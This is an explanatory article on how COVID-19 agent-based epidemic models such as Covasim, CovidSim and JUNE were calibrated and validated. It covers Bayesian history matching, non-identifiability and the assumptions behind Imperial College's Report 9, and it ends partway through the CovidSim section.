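# What COVID-19 agent-based models teach about validating simulations that guide policy

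## What is an agent-based epidemic model, and what is validation?

An agent-based model (ABM) of an epidemic is a computer simulation that represents each person in a population individually. Each simulated person, or agent, has an age, a home and a state of health, and the infection passes between agents when they meet. The epidemic curve, the daily count of infections across the population, results from these meetings and is not programmed in directly. Epidemiologists also call these simulations individual-based models or microsimulations. Some research teams adapted older influenza models to COVID-19, and others built new ones. *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful* (Von Hoene et al., 2026) found 536 studies that used COVID-19 ABMs between 2020 and 2023. Governments consulted a few of the models when deciding what to close and when to reopen it.

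Validation tests whether a model is accurate enough for its intended use. It requires evidence that the modellers did not use to build the model, and such evidence is hard to get during an epidemic.

### A small model in words

Covasim is an open-source ABM that researchers and health officials used in more than a dozen countries. Its design is simple enough to describe without code, and Kerr, Stuart and colleagues (2021) give its default parameter values in *Covasim*.

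The program first creates a synthetic population: artificial people whose ages and household sizes follow the statistics of a real place. In one standard set-up, everyone aged 6 to 22 attends a school or university and everyone from 22 to 65 goes to work. A pupil has about 20 contacts a day at school, a worker has about 16 at work, and everybody has about 20 more in shops, in parks and on buses.

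The simulation then advances one day at a time. Whenever an infectious agent has contact with a susceptible one, the program draws a random number to decide whether the virus spreads. The daily chance of transmission is roughly 5% for each household contact, 1% for each contact at school or work and 0.5% for each contact elsewhere. A newly infected agent spends about four and a half days "exposed", carrying the virus without spreading it, and then becomes infectious. Some agents never develop symptoms, while others become mildly ill or go on to need a hospital bed or intensive care. Agents either recover or die, with a default risk of death that rises with age from 2 in 100,000 infections among children under ten to about 16 in 100 among people over ninety.

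Suppose an office worker who lives with two other people catches the virus at the start of an epidemic and stays infectious for eight days. On an average day, the worker infects 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 people at home, 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 at work and 20 × 0.005 = 0.10 elsewhere. The total is 0.36 people a day, or about 2.9 over eight days (slightly fewer in practice, because the worker can't infect the same housemate twice). If the government closes workplaces, the program deletes the 16 work contacts, and the worker infects 0.20 people a day, or 1.6 over eight days.

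That total, averaged over everybody, is the reproduction number (R), the number of people one infected person goes on to infect. R0 is the value of R before anyone has immunity or takes precautions. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who led Imperial College London's COVID-19 team, explained to the UK's public inquiry in his *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that measures must block half of all transmission to bring R down to 1 if R0 is 2, and three quarters if R0 is 4. The share that must be blocked is 1 − 1/R0, or about 65% for the office worker's 2.9. Closing workplaces blocked only 44%, so if everyone resembled the office worker, it would slow this epidemic without stopping it.

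Modellers can also represent a closure by leaving the contacts in place and lowering the chance of infection per contact. Kerr and colleagues note that the two methods give very similar epidemic curves. They give different results once the model includes contact tracing, because the number of people to trace, test and quarantine depends on how many contacts each case still has.

### What the detail adds, and what it costs

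A compartmental model tracks group totals rather than individuals. The groups are typically the shares of the population that are susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered, and the model moves people between them at set rates. In the simplest version, the share of the population that catches the virus each day is β × S × I, where S is the susceptible share, I is the infectious share, and β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. β combines transmission in homes, offices and classrooms into one number. If infectious people recover at a rate γ, then R0 = β/γ. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. With the office worker's 0.36 infections a day and eight infectious days (γ = 1/8), R0 is again 2.9.

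That is enough for many questions, and a compartmental model is far quicker to run. But it is harder to use for comparing particular measures. To represent workplace closures, the modeller has to lower β and decide beforehand by how much. Ferguson says more generally that compartmental models mostly have to represent every such measure as a cut in contact rates or in R, whereas individual-based models are better suited to home isolation, contact tracing and working from home.

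The ABM still needs an assumption, but in a different place. The 44% above depends on the 1% daily chance of infection per work contact. If the true chance were 0.5%, closing workplaces would remove about 29% of this worker's transmission. Kerr and colleagues chose their relative weights for home, school, work and community to agree with time-use surveys and studies of infections whose setting was known. That is a reasonable basis, but a user who sees only the final curve would not know that it depends on these weights.

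Adding detail to a model also requires data. The fullest version of Covasim's synthetic population uses school sizes, enrolment rates, student-teacher ratios, workplace sizes, employment by age and survey tables of how age groups mix. Many teams had much less data. *Agent-Based Social Simulation of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Lorig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 126 early COVID-19 ABMs, of which 55 used real census data to build their populations and 28 used real data on people's movements. More detail means more parameters, too. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) counts 940 inputs in CovidSim, the Imperial College ABM on which the UK government partly relied in March 2020. Many of these inputs, such as the vaccination settings, played no part in the COVID-19 runs.

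### Four kinds of checking

Verification means checking that the code does what its authors intended. Ferguson says that formally proving this is rarely feasible except for the simplest epidemic models, so modellers rely on partial checks. One is to switch off the households, schools and workplaces in an ABM and see whether the results come close to those of a simple, well-understood compartmental model. A model can pass all such checks and still represent real epidemics inaccurately.

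Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model's output matches observed data, usually counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Covasim's default chance of infection per contact, 1.6% a day when the model does not distinguish settings, was calibrated to data from Washington and Oregon. Kerr and colleagues warn that this value is too low for New York City or Lombardy and may be too high for India's first wave. Because the value depends on the place as well as the virus, anyone using the model elsewhere has to calibrate it again.

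Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see which ones affect the output. Edeling and colleagues varied 19 of CovidSim's inputs over about 3,000 runs for each of two sets of policies. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths under one set and about two thirds under the other. One was the latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two concerned the response to the epidemic more than the virus. They were the assumed effect of social distancing on contacts and the delay before people with symptoms began to isolate. Modellers can use this kind of analysis to find which inputs they most need to get right, but not to check whether the values they chose are correct.

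Definitions of validation vary. Ferguson describes it as checking that a model gives an "adequate" description of the system, and he counts fitting the model to surveillance data as a common part of the process. Under a stricter definition, validation requires comparing the model with data that played no part in the fitting. Fitting is then calibration, because the data used to set the parameters cannot also test them. Ferguson describes this stricter test too, and explains that it is difficult because no two epidemics are identical, so modellers always have to re-estimate some parameters for the new case.

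SPI-M-O, the expert group that supplied the UK government with epidemic modelling, had little time to run such tests in 2020, so it validated models mainly by putting the same question to separate academic teams and comparing their answers. It always used at least two teams, and nearly always three or more. This is a good way to catch coding errors, and differences between the answers show how much the results depend on the modellers' choices. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because teams that all start from the same estimate of severity, or the same guess about how many people will stay at home, can agree closely and all be wrong.

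Whether a model is accurate enough also depends on what it is for. Covasim, for example, has an option in which everyone mixes at random, without households or schools. Kerr and colleagues recommend it for prisons and cruise ships but advise against it for large or complex populations. Similarly, a model that overstates deaths by 50% under every policy may still rank two policies correctly. That could help a minister choose between them, but it wouldn't help a hospital manager decide how many beds to prepare. A model can therefore be validated only for a particular use, and each new use needs its own evidence.

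### Forecasts, scenario projections and counterfactual estimates

Prediction is the use of models that matters most for policy, and people use the word for at least three kinds of statement. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes statements of what will happen from statements of what would happen if certain conditions held. A third kind describes what would have happened if a past decision had been different.

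A forecast is a prediction of what will happen. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, for example, gathered predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths one to four weeks ahead. In principle, a forecast is easy to test by comparing it with what later happened. If forecasters gave 95% ranges, about 95 in every 100 outcomes should fall inside them. Epidemic forecasts rarely reach beyond a few weeks because, as Ferguson explains, public behaviour and government policy change in the meantime.

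A scenario projection describes what would happen under specified conditions. The Scenario Modeling Hub, a sister project to the Forecast Hub, usually took two uncertain factors at a time, such as how many people would accept a vaccine and how easily a new variant would spread. It set a high and a low value for each and asked several teams to project all four combinations months ahead. Such a projection may miss because the model is bad or because the assumed conditions never came about. Howerton and colleagues therefore compared each scenario's assumptions with events, then scored the projections only for the weeks in which the assumptions had stayed close to reality. The assumptions stayed close for 22 weeks on average, until a variant arrived that no scenario had included. Because the four scenarios in a round contradicted one another, most were bound to drop out, and 31% of the scenario-weeks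 remained for scoring. A projection of deaths with no restrictions can't be checked against actual deaths once a government imposes restrictions.

A counterfactual estimate is an estimate of what would have happened if a past decision had been different. Vilches, Moghadas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns*, ran an ABM of the United States with and without vaccines and estimated that vaccination prevented about 241,000 deaths by the end of June 2021, with a 95% range of 201,000 to 281,000. Yamana, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US*, used a compartmental model to study nearly the same question, for a period ending four weeks earlier. They estimated that vaccination prevented about 123,000 deaths, with a range that included zero.

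Yamana and colleagues then tested how the estimate would change if people had behaved differently without vaccines. With R set 10% higher, to represent a public tired of precautions, the estimate rose to 260,000 deaths prevented. With R set 10% lower, to represent a more careful public, it fell to minus 25,000, meaning fewer deaths without the vaccines than with them over those months. Nobody can observe the United States of early 2021 without vaccines, so no later data will settle which figure is right. Only the run that includes vaccination can be checked, and its 247,000 deaths were close to the roughly 250,000 reported. But all three estimates start from that same run, so its good fit gives no reason to prefer one of them. Modelers therefore have to support a counterfactual estimate indirectly, by testing its parts and reporting openly how much the answer changes when the assumptions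 do.

Most COVID-19 ABMs made the kinds of statements that are harder to test. Of the 536 studies that Von Hoene and colleagues reviewed, 294 explored policies or health behaviours and 9 made real-time forecasts. Brouwer and colleagues think exploring policies and behaviours is the right use for models that represent the mechanism of transmission, which they call "notoriously poor at forecasting" but excellent for scenarios. A public record of missed forecasts supports the first judgement. The second is harder to establish because, when a scenario projection is wrong, modellers can often attribute the error to the scenario rather than the model.

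### Where the uncertainty comes from

Edeling and colleagues trace the uncertainty in a model's output to its parameters, its structure and its scenario. Parameter uncertainty is imperfect knowledge of the numbers used in the model, such as the length of the latent period. Running the model many times with different values shows how much this affects the output. Structural uncertainty concerns which processes the model includes. Early COVID-19 models left out fading immunity, for instance, because the modelers expected infection to protect people for at least a year. Rerunning a model can't reveal a process that is missing from its code, though a differently built model may. Scenario uncertainty concerns the conditions under which the model is run, especially which measures a government adopts and when. These categories are partly a matter of convention. Edeling and colleagues treat R0 as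 part of the scenario, for example, while others would call it a parameter. A published range of outcomes often covers only parameter uncertainty, and readers can easily mistake it for the total uncertainty.

All of them involve human behaviour. A model's behaviour rule determines what an agent does, and in 2020 this rule was often just a fixed number. In Covasim, for example, isolation by default reduces a person's risk of infecting others by 70% at home and 90% elsewhere. Ferguson told the inquiry that models typically hold behaviour constant except where an intervention changes it, and that very few are built to predict how people will respond, because nobody has a good quantitative understanding of that. Newer simulations use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, instead of hand-written behaviour rules.

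## How were the models fitted, and why is a good fit not enough?

An ABM has far more parameters than anyone could estimate from an epidemic curve. Modellers therefore take most of the values, such as the length of the infectious period, from published studies and adjust only a few others until the output resembles the data. Kerr and colleagues describe this as the typical way to calibrate Covasim, partly because many combinations of values could have produced the same reported cases. *Modelling the potential impact of mask use in schools and society*, which applied Covasim to the UK, fitted the least certain values: the number of people infected on 21 January 2020, the chance of transmission per contact, and, for each month from May to August, the daily chance that a person with symptoms took a test.

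Calibration methods differ in how they search for good parameter values and in what they return. Some return the single best-fitting set, and others return every set that fits acceptably. The difference matters for policy because two sets that fit equally well can lead to different advice.

### Tuning by hand

In the least formal kind of calibration, a modeller changes a value, reruns the model, compares the curves by eye and tries again. *Calibration of individual-based models to epidemiological data* (Hazelbag, Dushoff and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 84 studies from 2013 to 2018 that calibrated models of HIV, malaria or tuberculosis. Twelve described an informal search that nobody else could repeat, and for another 32 the reviewers couldn't tell how the search had worked. The remaining 40 combined a search algorithm with a numerical measure of fit. Only 31 of the 84 reported any validation.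 These figures don't cover COVID-19 models, but they give an idea of the field's habits shortly before 2020.

Hazelbag and colleagues accept that hand tuning can fit the data as closely as an algorithm does, and that it teaches modellers how their model behaves. But it usually ends with one set of values and no indication of how many others would have fitted as well. Some teams in the review tuned by hand because an algorithm had failed. One reported that calibration "was unable to resolve co-varying parameters" and adjusted those parameters by hand. An algorithm may fail in this way because the data can't determine the values, and picking one set by hand then hides the problem.

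### Automated search

A search algorithm needs a score to improve. Covasim's score, called the loss, adds up the gaps between the model and the data:

L = Σ w × |data − model|

The sum runs over every day and every type of data, each rescaled to be comparable, and w is the weight the modeller gives to each type. Kerr, Mistry and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling COVID-19 via test-trace-quarantine*, used this kind of score to fit Covasim to the Seattle area from January to early June 2020. The seven sets of data included daily diagnoses, daily deaths and the ages of the people affected. They fitted four parameters: the chance of transmission per contact, the change in that chance at work and in the community after the stay-at-home order, the same change in long-term care homes, and how much more likely people with symptoms were to be tested. A program called Optuna chose which values to try,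 concentrating on ranges where earlier trials had scored well.

The search took 104,000 runs. The best run had a loss of 15.6, and the team kept every run with a loss below 30, which left 15,092 sets of parameter values from the main calibration. The team used the spread of these sets to calculate the study's uncertainty ranges, so the ranges depend partly on the team's judgement in choosing 30 as the cut-off. Kerr and colleagues also warn against treating Covasim's loss as a rigorous statistical likelihood.

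Modellers fixed some values instead of including them in the search. The Seattle team started every run with 300 infections, the smallest number that gave a reasonable match, and found that a lower transmission rate could offset a larger number. A later Covasim study of England, *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants*, fixed the parameters for the period up to September 2020 at single values from earlier work and then searched for nine others. Fixing values keeps a search manageable, but the later results do not account for any other values that fitted the earlier period equally well.

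Particle swarm optimisation is another automated search. It starts with a scattering of candidate settings, called particles, and scores each one. Each particle then moves towards a mixture of the best setting it has found and the best that any particle has found, and the process repeats until the swarm settles. The method doesn't need the slope of the loss, which is useful when the model's output is noisy and irregular. In *Country-Wide Agent-Based Epidemiological Modeling Using 17 Million Individual-Level Microdata*, Hesam, Pijpers and colleagues (2024) used it on a model of the Netherlands with one agent for each of its 17.4 million inhabitants. Scoring a particle meant simulating the whole country, which their software could do in under five minutes on one node of a supercomputer. They fitted four parameters, one for each phase of restrictions, to represent behaviour such as mask-wearing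 that the model didn't simulate directly.

Particle swarm optimization returns a single best-fitting set of parameters. *June*, the paper that introduced a detailed ABM of England, warns that a single best fit may have little statistical relevance when the data and the model are this uncertain. It recommends looking for all the parameter settings that fit the data acceptably.

### Approximate Bayesian computation

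Bayesian statistics offers a way to do this. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The standard calculation needs the likelihood, the probability of seeing these data if a given set of parameter values were true. For an ABM, the likelihood is usually impossible to write down because it would have to account for every sequence of meetings and infections that could have led to the same totals.

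Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the likelihood with repeated simulation. The simplest version draws parameter values from the prior, runs the model with them and measures how far the output is from the data. It keeps only the values for which this distance is below a set tolerance. After many repetitions, the kept values approximate the posterior. A loose tolerance keeps values that fit poorly, but tightening it means rejecting nearly every run, so the method can take a lot of computing time.

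*Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) applied ABC to the Seattle calibration, with the same four parameters. It obtained 10,000 sampled sets of values but needed only about 5,300 runs of Covasim in the whole project, because it first ruled out most of the possible values and then ran ABC on a fast substitute for the model.

### Emulators and history matching

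That substitute is called an emulator. To build one, a modeller runs the ABM at a few hundred well-spread settings and fits a statistical formula to the results. The formula predicts what the ABM would produce at settings where it hasn't been run, and gives a margin of error for each prediction.

JUNE, the English model, could hardly be calibrated thoroughly without an emulator. It simulates about 55 million residents, and a single run takes about ten hours on 64 processor cores. In *Bayesian emulation and history matching of JUNE*, Vernon, Owen and colleagues (2022) wanted to explore 20 parameters. Testing every combination of just one high and one low value for each parameter would take just over a million runs, or about 1,200 years on that hardware.

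They used history matching, a method that researchers had applied to oil reservoirs and galaxy formation before Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, demonstrated it on a model of HIV in Uganda. Instead of looking for the best setting, history matching discards the settings that almost certainly won't fit. It gives each setting x an implausibility score:

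I(x) = |z − E(x)| / √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

Here z is the observed figure, such as deaths on a certain day, and E(x) is the emulator's prediction. V₁ is the variance of the emulator's own error, V₂ is the variance of the model discrepancy, and V₃ is the variance of the error in the observations. The score is therefore the gap between prediction and data, measured in standard deviations of these three sources of error combined. Modellers usually discard a setting if its score is above 3. The cut-off comes from a theorem that at least 95% of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. When there are many outputs, modellers commonly apply the cut-off to the setting's highest score.

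Vernon and colleagues began with 150 runs of JUNE, built an emulator for each output and discarded the implausible settings. They then ran JUNE again with settings from the remaining range, built better emulators and repeated the process, for five rounds in all. They matched deaths in England and its seven regions, and left out case counts because test availability kept changing. The remaining settings gave reasonable matches to the first wave. O'Gara and colleagues used the same method for Seattle in four rounds, tightening the implausibility cut-off from 3 to 2.5, and were left with 0.8% of a grid of 2.56 million settings.

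Unlike a search for the best fit, which always returns some settings, history matching can also rule out all of them. The modellers would then know that the model, or their estimate of its errors, needs revision.

Neural networks can serve as emulators too. In *Accurate Calibration of Agent-based Epidemiological Models with Neural Network Surrogates*, Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2022) trained one on many runs of Epicast, an American ABM, for several metropolitan areas at once, so they could fit some parameters jointly across all the areas. Joint fitting makes sense for a property of the virus, which shouldn't change from one city to the next, because the parameter can't then be adjusted separately for each city to make up for local peculiarities. But any emulator learns from the ABM's output, so it also reproduces the ABM's mistakes.

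### Model discrepancy

V₂ in the formula stands for model discrepancy, the gap that remains between a model and reality even with the best possible parameter values. Many modellers leave it out. The gap exists because a model simplifies how people live and how the virus spreads, so it can't reproduce a real epidemic exactly. Model discrepancy is separate from observation error, which is the gap between reality and the recorded figures.

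Suppose a region recorded 100 deaths one day and the emulator predicts 130 for some setting. The standard deviations are 5 for the emulator, 5 for the observation and 10 for the discrepancy. The score is then 30/√(25 + 25 + 100), or about 2.4, and the modeller keeps the setting. Setting the discrepancy to zero would raise the score to 30/√50, or about 4.2, and the modeller would discard the setting.

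Leaving the term out therefore makes the surviving range too narrow. It can also shift the range to the wrong place, because the best-matching settings may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel the model's faults. Vernon and colleagues say that including the term can prevent overfitting and reduces bias and overconfidence in predictions.

O'Gara and colleagues assumed no discrepancy because many earlier Covasim runs had matched the Seattle data, and they acknowledge that this rules out more parameter settings. They also assumed no observation error, expecting the parameter for testing people with symptoms to absorb any under-reporting of cases. The model can fit well this way, but the parameter then reflects both testing habits and under-reporting, so anyone who later changes it to simulate a testing campaign will change both.

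Nobody knows the size of the discrepancy in advance. Modellers can ask experts, build a separate statistical model of the errors, or inflate the total uncertainty. If they make the discrepancy term too large, they can rule out almost no settings and learn very little from the data.

### Overfitting

Epidemic data reflect both the trend and one-off events, such as a laboratory clearing a backlog or a care home outbreak doubling a small county's deaths for a week. A model overfits when it matches the effects of these events in the calibration data and so does worse on new data. The risk grows with the number of adjustable parameters. Hazelbag and colleagues could count both the fitted parameters and the target figures in 55 of the studies they reviewed. In 17 of these, the parameters appeared to outnumber the targets, which makes a close fit weak evidence. Even the other 38 may have had less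 information than the counts suggest, since successive points in a time series are not independent.

ABMs can also overfit through their random numbers. Two runs with identical parameters differ because chance decides who infects whom, so a search that keeps the runs closest to the data will keep some that matched it partly by luck. The Seattle search kept each set of parameter values paired with its random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of chance events. O'Gara and colleagues value these pairs as a library of simulated histories that resemble the real one, but they object that keeping pairs makes it hard to tell which parameter values fit in general, or which to use in another city.

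They therefore looked for values that would fit with any random seed, and tested them in 50 runs with new seeds. The runs matched diagnoses and deaths well, and active infections less well. But values that fit well across seeds can still do badly on new events. When they continued the simulations into the summer of 2020, their runs produced a sharp spike in infections after the stay-at-home order ended, while the original study's runs appeared to follow the data more closely.

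### Non-identifiability

A model overfits when it matches the data too closely. A model that doesn't overfit can still mislead, because different explanations, with different parameter values, may fit the data equally well. Modellers then call the parameters non-identifiable.

In a hypothetical epidemic with an R0 of 2.4, R has fallen to 1.2 since the government asked people to stay at home, and transmission falls in proportion to contacts. In model A, 62.5% of people comply and cut their contacts by 80%, while the rest carry on as before, so total contacts fall by 0.625 × 0.80 = 50%. In model B, everybody complies but cuts contacts by only 50%, perhaps because of work and family obligations, so total contacts also fall by 50%. Both models give an R of 1.2 and the same epidemic curve, so we can't tell which is right by how well they fit that curve.

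Suppose a minister asks whether to pay for a campaign to raise compliance to 90%. In model A, the reduction becomes 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%, so R falls to 2.4 × 0.28, or about 0.67, and the epidemic shrinks. In model B, everybody already complies, so the campaign achieves nothing and R stays at 1.2. The two models therefore give opposite advice about the campaign, even though they fit the data equally well. Model B would instead support making it easier for people to stay at home, for instance with sick pay, because a cut of just over 58% per person would bring R below 1.

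More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Hospital admissions and deaths follow from infections, and the two models have the same infections. Average mobility from mobile phones wouldn't help either, because average contacts have halved in both. A survey of individuals would. In model A it would find one group with very few contacts and another living normally, and in model B it would find everybody somewhere in the middle. (In a more realistic ABM, the people who ignore the rules would meet one another and catch the virus more often, so data on who was infected might also separate the two.)

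In the Seattle study, Kerr and colleagues calibrated Covasim twice, once with mobile-phone data on how far people had reduced their movements and once without. The best fits were almost equally good, with losses of 15.6 and 15.9, but they gave very different estimates of how far transmission per contact had fallen at work and in the community. With the phone data, the estimated fall was 12%, which Kerr and colleagues attributed to masks, distancing and hygiene. Without the phone data, it was 71%. Both fits imply about the same total fall in transmission in those settings. The phone data showed that movement there had dropped by roughly two thirds, and a third of the contacts at 88% of the usual risk leaves about 29% of the transmission, a fall of 71%.

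The two calibrations predict different outcomes when people go back to work. If masks and care had achieved the whole 71%, people could return to their offices safely as long as they kept their masks on. If masks and care had achieved 12%, a full return would roughly triple transmission in those places. The case counts couldn't show which was right, but the phone data could, because they measured one of the two quantities directly. The second calibration was only a check, and the conclusion that a full return would require much more testing and contact tracing came from the first.

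JUNE's calibration showed a similar trade-off, in which contact intensity could be high in companies or in households, but not in both. Eight of the 20 parameters remained relatively unconstrained after five rounds. Contact intensity in care homes could still take a wide range of values, although Vernon and colleagues expected that adding care-home deaths to the targets would narrow that range.

Modellers often set compliance by judgement. Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, studied a Dutch ABM that, like the example above, has separate inputs for the share of people who follow a measure and the strength of the measure. They found that this share had a crucial influence on the demand for intensive care, and they set its range, from 71% to 99%, by expert judgement.

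They also varied the inputs independently of one another, while noting that values estimated from data may be linked, as they are in the example above. Combining model A's compliance with model B's cut in contacts gives an R of 1.65, and the opposite combination gives 0.48. Neither fits the observed 1.2. Modellers who carry uncertainty forward from a calibration therefore need to keep whole sets of values together. If they kept both A and B, they would tell the minister that the campaign would leave R between 0.67 and 1.2. This range is less welcome than a single number, but it shows what has to be measured first.

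### How much more data does a more complex model need?

Srikrishnan and Keller (2018), in *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, studied this with an ABM about flooding that is small enough to analyse fully. Each year, the residents of an imaginary riverside town decide whether to abandon their homes. The simpler version has three parameters, and the chance of leaving depends only on how often the home has flooded in the past ten years. The fuller version adds a fourth parameter for the influence of empty plots next door.

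The authors generated artificial data with the fuller version, so they knew the right answer, and then tried to recover it. The rule they used for the log-odds of leaving in a given year was

−6 + 20 × F + 4 × V

where F is the share of recent years with a flood and V is the share of neighbouring plots that are vacant. One flood in ten years adds 2 to the total, and so does having half the neighbouring plots empty. Either one raises the yearly chance of leaving from about 0.25% to 1.8%. It is easy to see how a fit could confuse them, and in the fitted values a weaker response to floods did tend to go with a stronger response to neighbours.

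Small data sets were enough to identify the three-parameter version. For the four-parameter version, records of 25 homes were too few, even over 50 years. With 50 or 100 homes, even ten years of data strongly favoured the correct version. In general, observing more homes helped more than observing them for longer.

All of this assumes that the modeller knows which homes are empty. When Srikrishnan and Keller supplied only the total number of empty homes each year, the statistical tests gave essentially no evidence for the correct version over the simpler one, even with 100 homes and 50 years of data, because the totals don't show who lived next to whom.

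The experiment doesn't give a rule for how much data each extra parameter requires, and an epidemic differs from a flood. But the result is a concern for epidemic ABMs, because they have many more than four parameters and modellers mostly fitted them to totals, such as daily deaths in a region. In the flood model, the totals concealed how people responded to their neighbours, and an epidemic model would need to capture much the same behaviour if people copy one another's precautions.

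### Held-out data

The most direct safeguard is to hold some observations out of the fitting and test the model against them. Hesam and colleagues fitted their Dutch model to hospital admissions from 13 to 27 March 2020, about 15% of the series, and used it to predict the peak and the decline. The predictions matched the data well at the national level, but this is weaker evidence than it could be, because each phase of restrictions had its own parameter and admissions up to 27 March can contain little information about later phases.

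*On the Impact of School Closures on COVID-19 Transmission in Germany* (2023) used a German version of JUNE in a similar way. It fitted the model to deaths in five age groups in Rhineland-Palatinate up to 14 December, during the second wave, then predicted the rest of the wave until late February.

Held-out data are useful for detecting overfitting, because chance patterns in the fitted period won't recur, but they are less useful for detecting non-identifiability. If compliance stays the same, models A and B will both predict next month's cases correctly. Only data from a period in which compliance changed would distinguish them, and a minister considering a compliance campaign usually wants the answer before such data exist.

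What the modellers supply during the test period also matters. Kerr and colleagues fitted their Seattle model to data up to early June, compared it with the following three months, and found that it reproduced the trend in diagnoses. They gave it the actual number of tests carried out each day. This is a fair check of how the model turns infections and tests into diagnoses, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have forecast the summer trend.

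Holding data back also leaves less for fitting the model. Early in an epidemic, a team may have only two weeks of admissions data, and if it sets half of that aside, it will have a poorer fit when the government needs an answer. Hazelbag and colleagues report considerable debate about when holding data back is worthwhile.

### Matching several patterns at once

A wrong model may match one curve by luck but is less likely to match several unrelated ones. JUNE followed deaths in several English regions over the first wave without region-specific parameters. This is more impressive than a separate fit for each region would have been, because the differences between regions had to come from their populations, workplaces and households.

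The extra patterns have to provide separate information. *Model-based evaluation of alternative reactive class closure strategies against COVID-19*, a study of Italian schools, first estimated two transmission rates, one for households and one for the wider community, while schools were closed for the summer. It used two independent figures, an R of about 1.1 and a contact-tracing study in which 51.5% of household contacts caught the virus. The contact-tracing figure determines the household rate, and R then determines the community rate. Seattle's seven targets overlapped much more. Kerr and colleagues note that a model that matches the weekly average of diagnoses will also come reasonably close to the cumulative total.

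Comparing a model with a pattern it wasn't fitted to often shows where it stops being reliable. The German model predicted the incidence of infection much less precisely than deaths. Hesam and colleagues also calibrated a version with randomly generated residents to national admissions, but it did poorly in Eindhoven, Groningen and The Hague. Using real registry data on each resident instead reduced the error in those cities by 36% on average. *Why a Mayor cannot Change the Course of a Pandemic* (2023) used the German model to study local outbreaks after fitting it only to deaths across the whole state, so its local results need to be checked separately.

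Modellers must also decide how much weight to give each pattern when the patterns conflict, and that choice should depend on what the model is for. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that their model may fit active infections less well because they gave priority to reported cases and deaths.

### Simpler rival models

Srikrishnan and Keller advise starting with a simple model and adding a mechanism only when the data support it. A simpler model is also a useful benchmark. If a model with three parameters predicts held-out data as well as one with thirty, those data provide no evidence for the other twenty-seven. *Coupled epidemiological and wastewater modeling at the urban scale*, a study of Munich, takes a similarly simple approach to masks, distancing and other precautions unrelated to closures. It represents them all as one reduction in transmission and fits only the size of that reduction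 and the date it began. This avoids guessing how much each precaution contributed, but it also means a city can't use the model to decide which of them to keep.

Simple models can also leave out something important, which is a more serious limit. In the flood experiment, the three-parameter model left out the influence of neighbours, so fitting it exaggerated the influence of floods, and it predicted too many empty homes in later years. A small data set was still enough to make this wrong model look precise. Varying its three parameters would never have revealed that it needed a fourth for the influence of neighbours.

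## What did the dispute over CovidSim establish?

The Imperial College team had almost no British data on the virus when it ran CovidSim for the government in March 2020. It timed the epidemic so that simulated deaths in Great Britain by 14 March matched the official count of 20, and took its estimates of transmission and severity mainly from China.

Critics later challenged the results in three ways. Programmers criticized the quality of the code. A European group of computational scientists measured how strongly the results depended on the inputs. Physicists at the University of Edinburgh reran the model after the first wave. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one challenge for an answer to the others.

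### From influenza to Report 9

CovidSim started as a model of pandemic influenza, which the team published in 2005 and 2006 and later adapted to Ebola in West Africa. Ferguson told the inquiry that the program divides a map into one-kilometre squares, fills them with households that match the census, and assigns people to schools, universities and workplaces. For COVID-19, the team changed the parameters and added demand for hospital beds.

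Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used the model in *Report 9* to compare policies for Great Britain and the United States. They published the report on 16 March, after about four days of writing. They based their central R0 value of 2.4 on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed that 0.9% of infections would be fatal, that 4.4% would require hospital care, and that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care. In the model, about a third of transmission happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. They assumed twice as many contacts per person in schools as in other places, because this reproduced the share of children who had caught influenza in past pandemics.

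The model then needed numbers for how people would respond to each measure.

| Measure | Assumed compliance | Assumed change in contacts |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms isolate for 7 days | 70% | Down 75% outside the household |
| Their households quarantine for 14 days | 50% | Down 75% in the community, doubled at home |
| Over-70s keep their distance | 75% | Down 50% at work and 75% elsewhere, up 25% at home |
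| Everybody keeps their distance | All households | Down 25% at work and 75% in the community, up 25% at home |
| Schools and universities close | All schools, three quarters of universities | Up 50% at home for students' families, up 25% in the community |

Most of these numbers were informed guesses. In a paper for the government's scientific advisers on 25 February, the team had warned that, except for school closures, it had no reliable estimates of what such policies would do, "even for influenza", and that it had picked plausible values. Ferguson and colleagues described the assumptions in Report 9 as "largely conservative (i.e. pessimistic)". But Ferguson told the inquiry that he had thought the assumption about over-70s was optimistic. He kept it to show that hospitals would be overwhelmed even if it came true.

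The model projected that with no measures and no change in behaviour, which the report called unlikely, 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The British figure depends little on the model's detail. If 81% of about 65 million people catch a virus that kills 0.9% of those infected, about 474,000 die. Ferguson says the team later got almost identical results for the UK from a compartmental model.

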